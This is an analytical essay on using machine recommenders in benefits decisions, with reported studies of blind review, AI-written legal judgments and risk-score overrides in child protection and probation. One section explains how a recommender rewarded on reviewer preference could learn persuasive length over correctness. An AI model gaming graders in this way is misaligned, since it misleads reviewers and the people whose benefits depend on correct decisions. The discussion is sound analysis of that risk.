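Drafting every case twice is expensive, so an authority might do it only for some. Suppose that, once the facts are in, a caseworker needs two hours to reach an outcome and two more to write the letter. Comparing two drafts takes the reviewer an hour, and checking and signing a single draft takes an official half an hour. If machine drafts are free and q is 75 per cent, the first office gets these results per 1,000 cases:

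| Arrangement | Staff hours | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender drafts every case | 500 | 880 |
| Two drafts in a random 10 per cent | 950 | 882 |
| Both decide every case, but the caseworker writes a letter only after a disagreement | 2,900 | 900 |
| Two drafts in every case | 5,000 | 900 |

Writing the second letter only when the two decisions disagree saves 2,100 hours without changing any outcome. But the caseworker still has to decide every case and record the outcome before seeing the machine's draft, or the second opinion is no longer independent. This arrangement takes 120 extra hours for each correct decision it adds over using the recommender alone. With the better recommender and a reviewer whose q is 90 per cent, it adds only three correct decisions, each taking 725 extra hours. The arrangement also leaves little human writing to retrain the recommender on. In the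 first office, only about 70 of the 1,000 final letters would come from caseworkers.

The random sample corrects very few decisions and is mainly useful for measuring how well the arrangement works. But 100 double-drafted cases would contain only about 16 disputes, too few to distinguish a q of 75 per cent from the threshold of 62.5 per cent. Distinguishing them would take about 46 disputes, or nearly 290 double-drafted cases, and someone would have to establish the right answer in each dispute. If that person also investigates the sampled cases in which both drafts agree, the office learns how large group d is, which it could not learn from the disputes alone.

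Breast-screening studies report savings from a similar arrangement, but these are possible because two people already read every image. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI. Ordinary human reads fell by 46.4 per cent and arbitration reads rose by 60.3 per cent. Total reading time fell by 32.1 per cent, counting an arbitration read as five ordinary ones. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the number of human reads would fall by 31 per cent with one arbitrator but by only 19 per cent with three. A benefits office with one caseworker per case could not save time in this way, because it has no second reader to replace.

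### Finding out which draft was right

All these calculations assume that somebody can later tell which draft was right. Often nobody can, because an outcome is seen only for the decision taken, a problem called selective labels. When a judge demands cash bail from an arrested person, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without it. Arbitration has the same problem, because the authority never sends out the rejected draft, so no appeal can test it. Appeals also reveal mostly errors against parents, because a parent who wrongly receives support has little reason to complain.

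Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a trial design that solves part of this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a computer-generated risk recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Because the split was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, the judge releases 15 more of these people when the recommendation is available. The judge must then have demanded unnecessary bail from 15 fewer, even though nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions in either group. The researchers can directly count the people in each group who were released and then offended. Together, the two differences between the groups show whether the recommendation reduced errors. In Dane County, it made no significant difference.

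The design measures a difference between two arrangements but not how often either is wrong. It also gives only a range for how well the algorithm would have done alone. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists the judge's 943 decisions made without the recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have recommended bail, and the researchers could see what happened next. In another 89, the judge demanded bail where the algorithm would not have, so no one can know how those people would have behaved without bail.

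An authority could test arbitration in the same way, by randomly assigning some cases to it and others to the recommender alone. But the trial itself can change how officials behave. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that judges like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it altogether. Similarly, a reviewer who gets two drafts in one case out of ten might treat them differently from one who compares drafts all day, so a q measured on a small sample may not hold once the office uses arbitration everywhere.

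Even a perfect trial would leave open whether a decision on the parent's benefit was correct, because later events can show whether a released person offended but not whether a child's illness was "serious" in the legal sense. The authority would need a panel or an appeals body to judge both drafts. Ankestyrelsen's review of unappealed decisions shows that such checking is possible, though each verdict is a legal judgment that another body might not share.

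### When following precedent is not clearly right

Experiments with judges show how much can depend on an official's judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across versions of the case, the precedent either supported or opposed the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which should not have affected the legal question. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done. The judges gave precedent less weight and were easier on the remorseful defendant. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Most of the other models they tested also resembled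 the students more than the judges.

A second experiment used a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law should govern a claim after a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time. By comparison, 61 federal judges had done so in 52 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

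Posner and Saran argue that no objective standard can settle whether the models or the judges decided better. Judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust, and over time such departures help the law develop. In the war-crimes case the precedent was not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges there because few people would prefer students on the bench. That argument is not very strong, since students could be better at this one task and worse at the rest of the job. Three of the 31 judges also gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts, which looks like carelessness. In the accident case sympathy made no difference to the judges, so their departures are hard to explain as mercy.

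The disagreement changes the numbers that go into the formula. In the first office, 100 disputes count as wins for the recommender and 60 as wins for the caseworker. Suppose that in 40 of the recommender's 100, the caseworker had departed from an old precedent because medical knowledge had changed, and the appeals board later accepts that reason. Group b shrinks to 60 and group c grows to 100. The recommender now scores 84 per cent and the caseworker 88, although the drafts are the same. A reviewer who had learned to trust the recommender would have been siding with the less accurate drafter.

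## Hiding who wrote each draft

Whether arbitration is worthwhile depends largely on how often the reviewer picks the better draft. The administrative Turing test might improve this by hiding who wrote each draft. The argument is that a reviewer who knows the source will let it sway the choice, so hiding it leaves only the quality of the two drafts to judge and the reviewer picks the better one more often.

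Slosser proposes the same design for a different reason. He argues that the law requires a decision letter to give a legal basis that the applicant can challenge, not to explain how the official's brain produced the decision. If a machine's letter meets that standard, its origin should not matter. This is a reason to allow blind review, but it does not show that blind reviewers choose better.

### What a label does to a lawyer's judgment

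There is good evidence that who wrote a document matters to lawyers when they judge it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate legal documents for correctness and language. Some documents were labelled as written by a person and others as written by AI. Participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a person had written.

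Knowing that a machine wrote a draft does not always make reviewers rate it lower. Harasta and colleagues list earlier research in which people gave lower ratings to AI-written emails, news articles and translations, but they also mention an experiment in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to one person's. Participants in that experiment were told that the algorithm's advice drew on many people's estimates. A recommender trained on thousands of past decisions fits that description fairly well, so it is hard to predict which way the reviewers in a particular office would lean, and blind review would remove the need to find out.

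The experiment shows that labels change ratings, but not that they make the ratings worse. The influence may not always be a bias, because a reader who cannot check every statement in a document may sensibly give some weight to its source. In 2024, lawyers had reason to be wary of AI-written law.

Reviewers may also care about how their choices look to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to categorise images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. A human-resources specialist's ratings helped decide who would get a second, better-paid job. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5 per cent of cases when their switching was private and in 26.2 per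 cent when it was visible. Accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4 per cent compared with 79.1 per cent.

Almog had told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the AI-assisted task. Assuring the specialist of the workers' good records, and letting the workers know, also made no difference. The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgment, and the fear was realistic. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, although their pay depended only on the accuracy of the colleague they ended up with.

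A head of office who signs the machine's draft nine times in ten might have the same worry. If the drafts are anonymous, the reviewer cannot reject the machine's for the sake of appearances, even if a manager counts the choices afterwards. But categorising images for ten dollars is very different from deciding benefits, and officials might just as easily worry about rejecting the output of a system their managers had paid for.

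### Blind comparisons in Colorado

The closest published test of author-blind review in a benefits office comes from Colorado's unemployment agency, where Magesh and colleagues tried their tool for drafting questions to workers and employers. They took 200 old claims from people who had left their jobs and gave each to four of eight caseworkers, two using the tool and two working without it. The caseworkers handled ten claims a week and alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without. They produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one caseworker was promoted partway through.

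Six people from the agency's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing where any draft came from. They said which draft would be better to send to a real recipient and how strongly they preferred it. Besides the two kinds of trial draft, the pairs included the questions the agency had sent when it first handled the claim (the "historical" drafts) and questions the model had written with no human editing.

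| Drafts compared | Which the quality reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker with tool or caseworker alone | No significant difference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Model alone or historical | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Caseworker alone or historical | Caseworker 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |
| Caseworker with tool or model alone | Caseworker with tool (p < 0.001) | 202 |
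| Caseworker alone or model alone | Caseworker alone | No figures given |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reviewers had no real preference. The model's lead over the historical drafts could therefore easily be due to chance.

The tool also did not save a significant amount of time. Caseworkers who used it finished an average of 4 seconds sooner, and when they sent questions, they asked an average of 4.3, compared with 3.8 without it. With or without the tool, they decided to ask something in 87 per cent of claims. All eight nevertheless called it useful, and half believed it saved them time. They sent the model's questions unchanged in 22 per cent of cases and discarded them all in 1 per cent, so they did not automatically accept or reject its work.

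Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for how the model could do better than the agency's past work and still not help the people using it. The eight caseworkers may have been more skilled than average, since the agency did not pick them at random. They also worked in easier conditions, with no backlog and with all the information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they were in a trial (a Hawthorne effect). Each explanation would also account for why the caseworkers' unaided drafts beat the historical ones, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

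Some of the model's apparent lead may also come from tidier writing, which reviewers can see even when they don't know who wrote each draft. Officials had often written the historical questions in a hurry, and some were vague or ungrammatical. Before training the tool on such questions, the researchers had a larger model correct the grammar and make them more specific.

The last pairing in the table is the most relevant to arbitration because it compares a caseworker's own draft with a machine's own draft, and the caseworkers won. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced caseworker in ideal conditions, presumably because both beat the historical drafts by similar margins. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison. But caseworkers in a real office have backlogs, so the drafts they send to arbitration might be more like the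 historical ones.

The trial also suggested that the tool helps weaker caseworkers catch up, but the evidence comes from only two people. Both said that the tool often helped them find new topics. When working alone, they wrote clearly worse drafts than their colleagues, and with the tool the gap disappeared.

The trial differed from the full design in other ways. The drafts were lists of questions, so no reviewer had to choose between granting and refusing a claim. Nobody sent the questions, so the trial could not show whether the preferred ones would have brought in better facts or led to a better decision. The model was small by today's standards, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the claims data could not leave the agency's secure system. A current model might win many more of the comparisons.

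### Law professors compare answers

In a larger blind comparison, experts preferred AI answers to those of their peers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contract-law professors from fourteen American law schools, who all taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by other professors. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of NotebookLM with access to the casebook, answered all 40.

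The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers. Each time they had to choose which they would rather give a student, and they could not call a tie. The AI answers won 75.33 per cent of the comparisons with human ones. All sixteen professors preferred the AI overall, though one did so in only 56 per cent of cases. They flagged 3.53 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06 per cent of their colleagues'. The best professor's answers won 51 per cent of their comparisons with AI answers, and the worst professor's won 3 per cent.

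The comparison was uneven, however. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer, to avoid research, and to imagine that they had a long queue of students and a faculty meeting to get to. A caseworker deciding about a sick child has hours and a file to work from. We can learn a lot from the result about quick answers, but much less about how a machine's draft would compare with a carefully prepared one.

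The judging was quick too, at about 45 seconds a pair in the researchers' own tests. Longer answers won more often, even though the researchers had told the AI systems to keep to the length of a typical human answer. Length was the only one of the seven writing features they measured that significantly helped an answer win, and being easier to read counted against an answer. The AI won more often than these features would predict, so they explain only part of its lead. The rest may come from better legal content, as Salinas and colleagues think, or from some quality of the writing that they did not measure.

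There is some reason to trust the professors' judgments. They had marked 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and the AI's lead was about the same on these as on the open-ended ones. Professors would presumably notice a plain error on such questions. But the study still measured which answers they preferred, not which were correct. Salinas and colleagues chose this design because two opposite answers to a legal question can both be good. That works for teaching, where a student can learn from either. A benefits office has to grant or refuse the parent's application, and the better-argued letter may give the wrong decision.

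A blind choice still depends on the reviewer as well as the drafts. Two professors who saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, agreed about two-thirds of the time on most kinds of question and about three-quarters of the time on policy questions. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, mentions seventeen American law professors who graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a correlation of .58 with the others', where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hiding the author does not reduce this variation, so whether a parent wins could still depend on the reviewer.

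Salinas and colleagues checked whether the professors who wrote the best answers were also the best at recognising other people's good answers. They found no strong link, though with only sixteen professors they could have missed a modest one. An authority that promotes its best drafter to reviewer should not assume that this person will be as good at judging drafts as at writing them.

### Guessing the author

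All this assumes that reviewers don't know who wrote each draft. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) describes a blind marking of Indian law exam scripts in which graders often commented that they suspected AI had written an answer because its style differed from a person's.

Salinas and colleagues standardised the typography and randomised which answer appeared on the left. They also warned the professors not to read anything into friendly openings, such as praise for the question, because many of the human answers had them too. The warning may have discouraged the professors from guessing who wrote each answer, but it is not evidence that they were unable to guess.

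The caseworker's style can also reveal who wrote each draft. Magesh and colleagues noticed that many Colorado caseworkers keep a personal bank of questions, which they copy and adapt for each claim. A head of office who has read a colleague's favourite phrases for years will recognise them and can infer that the other draft is the machine's.

Even when drafts are perfectly disguised, their quality is a clue to who wrote them. If one of the professors had assumed that whichever answer seemed better was the AI's, that guess would have been right about three times in four, because the AI won about three-quarters of its comparisons with people. The more a recommender outperforms the caseworkers, the easier its drafts are to identify, so review can stay blind for long only if both write about equally well.

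Olsen and colleagues mix the aim of passing for human with the aim of writing the better draft, and the two can conflict. An AI whose drafts are preferred three-quarters of the time could fail a strict Turing test for that very reason. A recommender that copied the thin reasons in an average municipal letter might be impossible to tell from a caseworker, but nobody should want its drafts.

Hiding the author has some value even when reviewers often guess correctly. A reviewer who distrusts machines might identify the author 75 per cent of the time and mistakenly distrust the caseworker's draft the other 25 per cent. If the distrust is equally strong each time, the net bias against the machine is half what it would be with open labels, though reviewers will now mark down some caseworkers' drafts because they look machine-made. An office could find out how often its reviewers guess correctly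 by asking them to name the author after each choice.

### Convincing drafts that are wrong

Experts who read AI-written judgments closely have judged them much more harshly than the law professors did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a case description. The models had the same time limits but, unlike the human candidates, could search earlier rulings. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8.

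All three received zero for their use of legal provisions. The examiners found citations of provisions that do not exist and of real ones irrelevant to the point at issue. One judgment was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4.1 based its reasoning on a problem that was not in the case. Yet it got 7 out of 10 points for language, and Karp and colleagues report that its text looked almost like a professional's. The judgments seemed legally sound to the examiners at first, and they changed their minds only on closer reading.

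The examiners probably knew which papers the models had written. Karp and colleagues describe no blinding, the models' papers came in after the human candidates had finished, and one examiner commented on the danger of AI leading lawyers astray. The marks may therefore include some of the prejudice that Harasta and colleagues measured. But the criticism that a judgment cited a non-existent article doesn't depend on the examiners' attitudes, because anyone can check it. Some of the other criticisms are less reliable. According to the paper, the examiners faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the same case needed one. At least one of those criticisms must be wrong, unless the paper misreports them.

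We can't assume that blindness explains the difference between the Polish and American results, because the studies differed in other ways. The Polish examiners read whole judgments and marked them against set criteria, while the professors chose between short answers in under a minute. The languages, legal systems and models also differed. All three models in the Polish exam are now well behind the best, and today's models would probably invent fewer provisions. The examiners' first impression is still a warning for blind review, because a reviewer with many cases waiting may never read a draft a second time.

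Reviewers can tell a correct draft from a merely convincing one only by checking it against the file and the statute book, and hiding who wrote it does not make them check. It might even make them less careful, because they may look up the citations in a letter they know a machine wrote but not in one they think a colleague probably wrote. The office could check the citations in both drafts before the reviewer sees either. That would catch an invented article, but not a real one applied to the wrong facts.

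### What winning drafts teach the recommender

The recommender retrains on signed decisions, so reviewers' preferences shape its future drafts. In the first hypothetical office, the two drafts propose the same outcome in 840 of 1,000 cases, and that outcome is right in 780 of them and wrong in 60. In those 840 cases, choosing one draft over the other can reward only better reasons or better writing.

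That leaves 160 cases in which the drafts disagree. A reviewer with a selection accuracy of 75 per cent picks the right draft in 120 of them and the wrong one in 40. So only 120 of 1,000 choices favour a draft because it reached the right result. Many of the choices in the 840 cases where the drafts agree may still do some good, since clear and complete reasons are part of a good decision. But in 60 of those cases both drafts are wrong, and the one the reviewer finds more persuasive goes into the training data as an example to follow.

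How much the recommender learns about persuasion depends on how it is trained. If it only imitates signed letters, it will slowly pick up whatever those letters have in common. If the authority instead rewards it each time the reviewer prefers its draft, it will learn what reviewers like much faster. If reviewers share the professors' taste for length, its letters will grow longer.

The problem is well known in AI graders. *SoK* notes that they favour long answers and that a training process can learn their preferences and exploit them. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the three Polish judgments, giving it the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points, and gave each judgment 28 points for the legal provisions, where the examiners had given none. An authority that used such a grader to save its reviewers' time would be training its recommender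 to produce judgments like these.

Human reviewers who check the law should be harder to fool, but the Polish examiners' first impression suggests that they can still be fooled. An office could reduce the risk by separating the choice of outcome from the choice of letter. The reviewer would first see only the proposed outcomes, with notes on the main facts and rules behind each, and decide which outcome is right. The reviewer would then choose or edit a letter. The authority could use the first decision to train the recommender's choice of outcome and the second to train its writing.

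### What a blind reviewer does not know

Hiding the author also hides the author's track record. Suppose a reviewer who reads the file favours the right draft 75 per cent of the time, whoever wrote it. In the hypothetical office with the better recommender, the recommender is right in 60 of the 70 disputes. The reviewer's reading will favour the caseworker in 22.5 of the 70 on average, but the recommender is right in 15 of those, so a reviewer who knew the authors and their track records would side with the recommender every time. That reviewer would get 60 disputes right, compared with an average of 52.5 for a blind reviewer.

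This objection is weaker than it looks. An official who always sides with the recommender adds nothing, and the office would do better to drop the second draft. In the first office, where the recommender is right in 100 of 160 disputes, arbitration is worthwhile and the overall record makes no difference, because a reviewer who knew the record should still choose the caseworker's draft whenever the file supports it. On these assumptions, knowing which drafter is better overall helps only in offices that should not be using arbitration.

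Knowing what kinds of mistake each drafter makes is much more useful. Suppose 40 of the first office's 160 disputes depend on a recent change in medical knowledge, and the caseworker is right in 36 of these. In the remaining 120, the recommender is right in 96. A reviewer who knew this pattern and could see who wrote each draft would follow the caseworker in the 40 and the recommender in the 120, and get 132 right. The blind reviewer gets 120 right. Hiding who wrote each draft therefore gives this office 12 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000 cases, more than half of the 20 that arbitration added.

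The blind reviewer might recover some of these from the drafts, for example by noticing that only one mentions the new findings. The informed reviewer's advantage also depends on somebody having measured the pattern, and on reviewers applying it to the right cases instead of distrusting machines in general.

An office can do both. The reviewer could record a choice without knowing who wrote each draft, then see the names and change the choice only by giving a reason. The records would show how often reviewers changed their choice after seeing the names, and a later check of the disputed cases could show whether the changes were improvements. However, once the names are visible, the reviewer also knows that a manager can count how often they switched to the machine's draft. The workers in Almog's study were less accurate in that situation.

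## Field studies of officials who override a recommendation

Officials in child protection, probation and the courts have worked with algorithmic recommendations for years and often override them. Few of these officials choose between two independent decisions, because they have usually seen the algorithm's recommendation before making their own. The closest arrangement to independent arbitration is at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a supervisor can decide what to do when a risk score conflicts with the call handler's judgment.

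### A supervisor at the hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports from teachers and others who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. State law requires an investigation when the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener collects the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

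Since August 2016 screeners have also used software that the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes as the first of its kind in child welfare. Its developers built it from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The software uses county records, such as earlier reports about the family, to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, where 20 marks the riskiest 5%, or the highest score if the report names several children. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this because a high score could then reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

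The software also proposes a decision at the two ends of the scale. Under the rules in force in 2024, a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household triggers a high-risk default, which presets the form to "investigate". A score of 12 or less, if all the children are at least seven, triggers a low-risk default, which presets it to "do not investigate". In both cases the screener sees the label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a supervisor must explicitly approve a decision not to investigate a high-risk family, but a screener can investigate a low-risk family without that approval.

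Suppose a teacher reports that a child came to school without a coat, and the family's long record produces a score of 19. The screener learns that the child left the coat on the bus that morning and recommends no investigation. The supervisor must then choose between the screener's recommendation and the software's default, much as a reviewer would in arbitration. But the two opinions are not fully independent, because the screener ran the software before making the recommendation. The supervisor also knows which opinion is the software's, and has only a label from it to weigh against the screener's reasons.

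In the early period, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults. That figure counts only the overrides they approved. Nobody can work out how accurately the supervisors chose which defaults to override without knowing how many overrides they turned down and what happened to those families.

### When the scores were wrong

Soon after the launch, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zero for facts that the records contained, including some about a family's earlier contact with child protection. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but researchers could see whether staff followed the wrong ones.

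*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the risk scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen, and found that staff were generally less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all families with a high-risk flag, but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been right, because more than half of the investigated families with too-low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

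The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is good evidence that call screeners did not simply follow the software's score. It is weaker evidence that they could correct the software when it was working properly. The screeners had heard the allegation and could open the family's real records, so they could see the history that the software had missed. A screener who noticed three earlier investigations where the software had counted none was catching a data error, which is easier than catching a mistaken judgment about a correct file. The study also measured the screeners mainly against the software's own corrected score.

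The scoring errors were not random either. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the data in the longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and report that they could partly predict from a case's characteristics how wrong its score would be. The families whose scores were too low may therefore have differed from other families in ways that would have worried a screener anyway.

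The longer version also found a slight tendency towards automation bias. Staff investigated families with a mistaken high-risk flag more often than similar families without one, and those investigations led to services less often. Only 41 families had a mistaken flag, and the result missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. This tendency is compatible with the earlier finding, because staff could have investigated wrongly flagged families less often than correctly flagged ones but still more often than if they had not been flagged.

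The effect, if real, appeared in the one place where screeners needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the software. Screeners may have stopped asking for approval, or supervisors may have refused it. These explanations have opposite implications for arbitration, because only the second would mean that the senior official deferred too much. Both versions of the study analyse the final decision on each family, so neither can show which explanation is correct.

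De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well partly because they had learned to read the raw records before the software existed. Screeners who started later might depend more on the software.

### The racial gap

Overrides could also do harm if officials made them more readily for some families than for others. Fogliato and colleagues compared how often staff investigated reports involving a Black child with how often they investigated other reports. They also worked out what would have happened if the software's scores alone had determined which families were investigated, with the same total number of investigations going to the highest-scoring families.

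| | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the software | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Software alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The software did not change the gap, but without the staff it would have widened that gap. The staff applied the score to Black children in the same way as to other children, but they also gave weight to factors besides the score, which happened to offset part of the difference in scores.

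Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the software. They found that introducing it narrowed the overall racial gap by 19 per cent, the gap between families with the same score by 46 per cent, and the gap in the highest-risk band by 83 per cent. The county relies on these results when it says the software is reducing racial disparities. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had built the software under contract to the county.

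The studies cover different periods and measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues' data end in 2017, before the low-risk default existed, and their table gives unadjusted investigation rates. Rittenhouse and colleagues followed the county until 2020, through two later versions of the software. Their figure of 46 per cent is for families with the same estimated risk, after adjusting for factors such as the type of allegation and the children's ages. It represents 2.7 percentage points of a 5.9-point gap.

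In the highest-risk band, much of the narrowing seems to have come from the county investigating more white families, rather than fewer Black families. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether those children needed help, and Rittenhouse and colleagues make no claim about that. The simulation also does not show that staff were right to depart from the scores. If the scores reflected real differences in danger, the gap could have narrowed partly because the county did not visit some children it should have visited.

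### Teams that could see a score

A better way to judge overrides is to find out what happened to all the children, including those nobody investigated. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) does this for a large Colorado county by linking child-protection files to statewide hospital records. Hospitals record an injury whether or not a social worker has visited, so the linked records largely avoid the problem of selective labels.

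In this county, a group of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, discusses each report and must reach a unanimous decision, with no outside arbitrator. In a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children, a computer randomly chose the households for which the team could see a risk score. The score again ran from 1 to 20, but it drew only on past records, not the new allegation. Team members heard the full allegation first and could then look at the score, which they did in at least 73 per cent of cases.

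Access to the score seems to have protected children. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Both results are statistically borderline, and Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index. However, all six kinds of visit became less common, and the index results held up under many checks.

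The score helped by changing which families teams chose to investigate within each range of scores. Teams that could see it did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. The children they chose not to investigate later came to less harm than the children whom teams without the score had passed over. When teams with the score did investigate, they found an existing injury in about 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without the score.

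Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes partly support this. When the score was available, the teams more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that place the allegation in time, such as "new" and "prior". The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams recorded uncertainty in their notes.

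The law did not allow a comparison group in which the software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They assumed it would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. For children whom staff had investigated but the software would not have, they made assumptions that favoured the software. Teams with the score still did better under realistic assumptions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams, but much weaker evidence that the teams did better than the software would have alone.

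It also shows that counting overrides can miss the software's effect. An office that checked only how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the software had none. In arbitration, too, a machine draft might lead a reviewer to notice something in the file that makes them choose the caseworker's draft.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report smaller effects from another large county in the western United States. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss as many as four reports an hour, and again nobody arbitrates. From December 2021, morning teams could see a risk score, but afternoon teams could not because of a technical limit in the computer system.

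The data contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child in each report. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the software made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families, by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points depending on which other factors the analysis included. It did not make them more likely to investigate high-risk families. Some families also moved from a formal investigation to a gentler assessment. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. The staff may have learned from the score, or they may have stopped paying attention to it when they looked it up.

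These results deserve less weight than the Colorado trial. The main calculations use only 6,845 of the observations. Haim and Vaithianathan present the study as a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the software arrived, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible, so they cannot rule out that morning teams had always decided differently. After the launch, the raw investigation rates were 48 per cent for morning teams and 37 per cent for afternoon teams, the opposite of what one would expect if access to the score reduced investigations.

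Haim and Vaithianathan still reasonably conclude that officials may gradually come to ignore a score they are free to ignore. They suggest a presumption that high-risk reports need investigation unless the team gives reasons for overriding it, a rule close to Allegheny's high-risk default. Vaithianathan led the team that built the Allegheny software and helped develop the software used in the Colorado trial, so the child-protection evidence comes from fairly few people and products.

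### Overrides that made predictions worse

The largest body of evidence comes from federal probation in the United States, and it is much less favorable to the officials. Probation officers supervise people after prison or instead of it. An officer scores each person on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and the total determines which of four risk levels the person is assigned. Officers supervise people at higher levels more closely. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can ask to change it, but a supervisory officer must review and approve any change.

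The supervisory officer acts somewhat like an arbitrator between the score and the officer who disagrees with it, but that officer also filled in the form that produced the score. The supervisor treats the score as the default and decides whether to let the officer depart from it.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined the records of 259,571 people. Officers overrode the assessed risk level for 10.6 per cent of them, and about 99 per cent of these overrides raised it. Of the roughly 22,000 people assessed at the highest level, officers moved only 33 down.

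The researchers then checked whether the old or the new risk level better predicted who would be rearrested within two years. They compared the two using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of new level |
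|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The largest decline has little to do with officers' judgment, because official policy recommended initially placing people convicted of sex offences in the highest level while the officer investigated further. Officers did this for 93 per cent of the people whose recommendations they overrode on that ground. With nearly everyone in the same level, the level cannot predict which of them will be arrested. The study also counted arrests for any new offence, including minor ones, while the policy was presumably meant to prevent rarer, more serious crimes.

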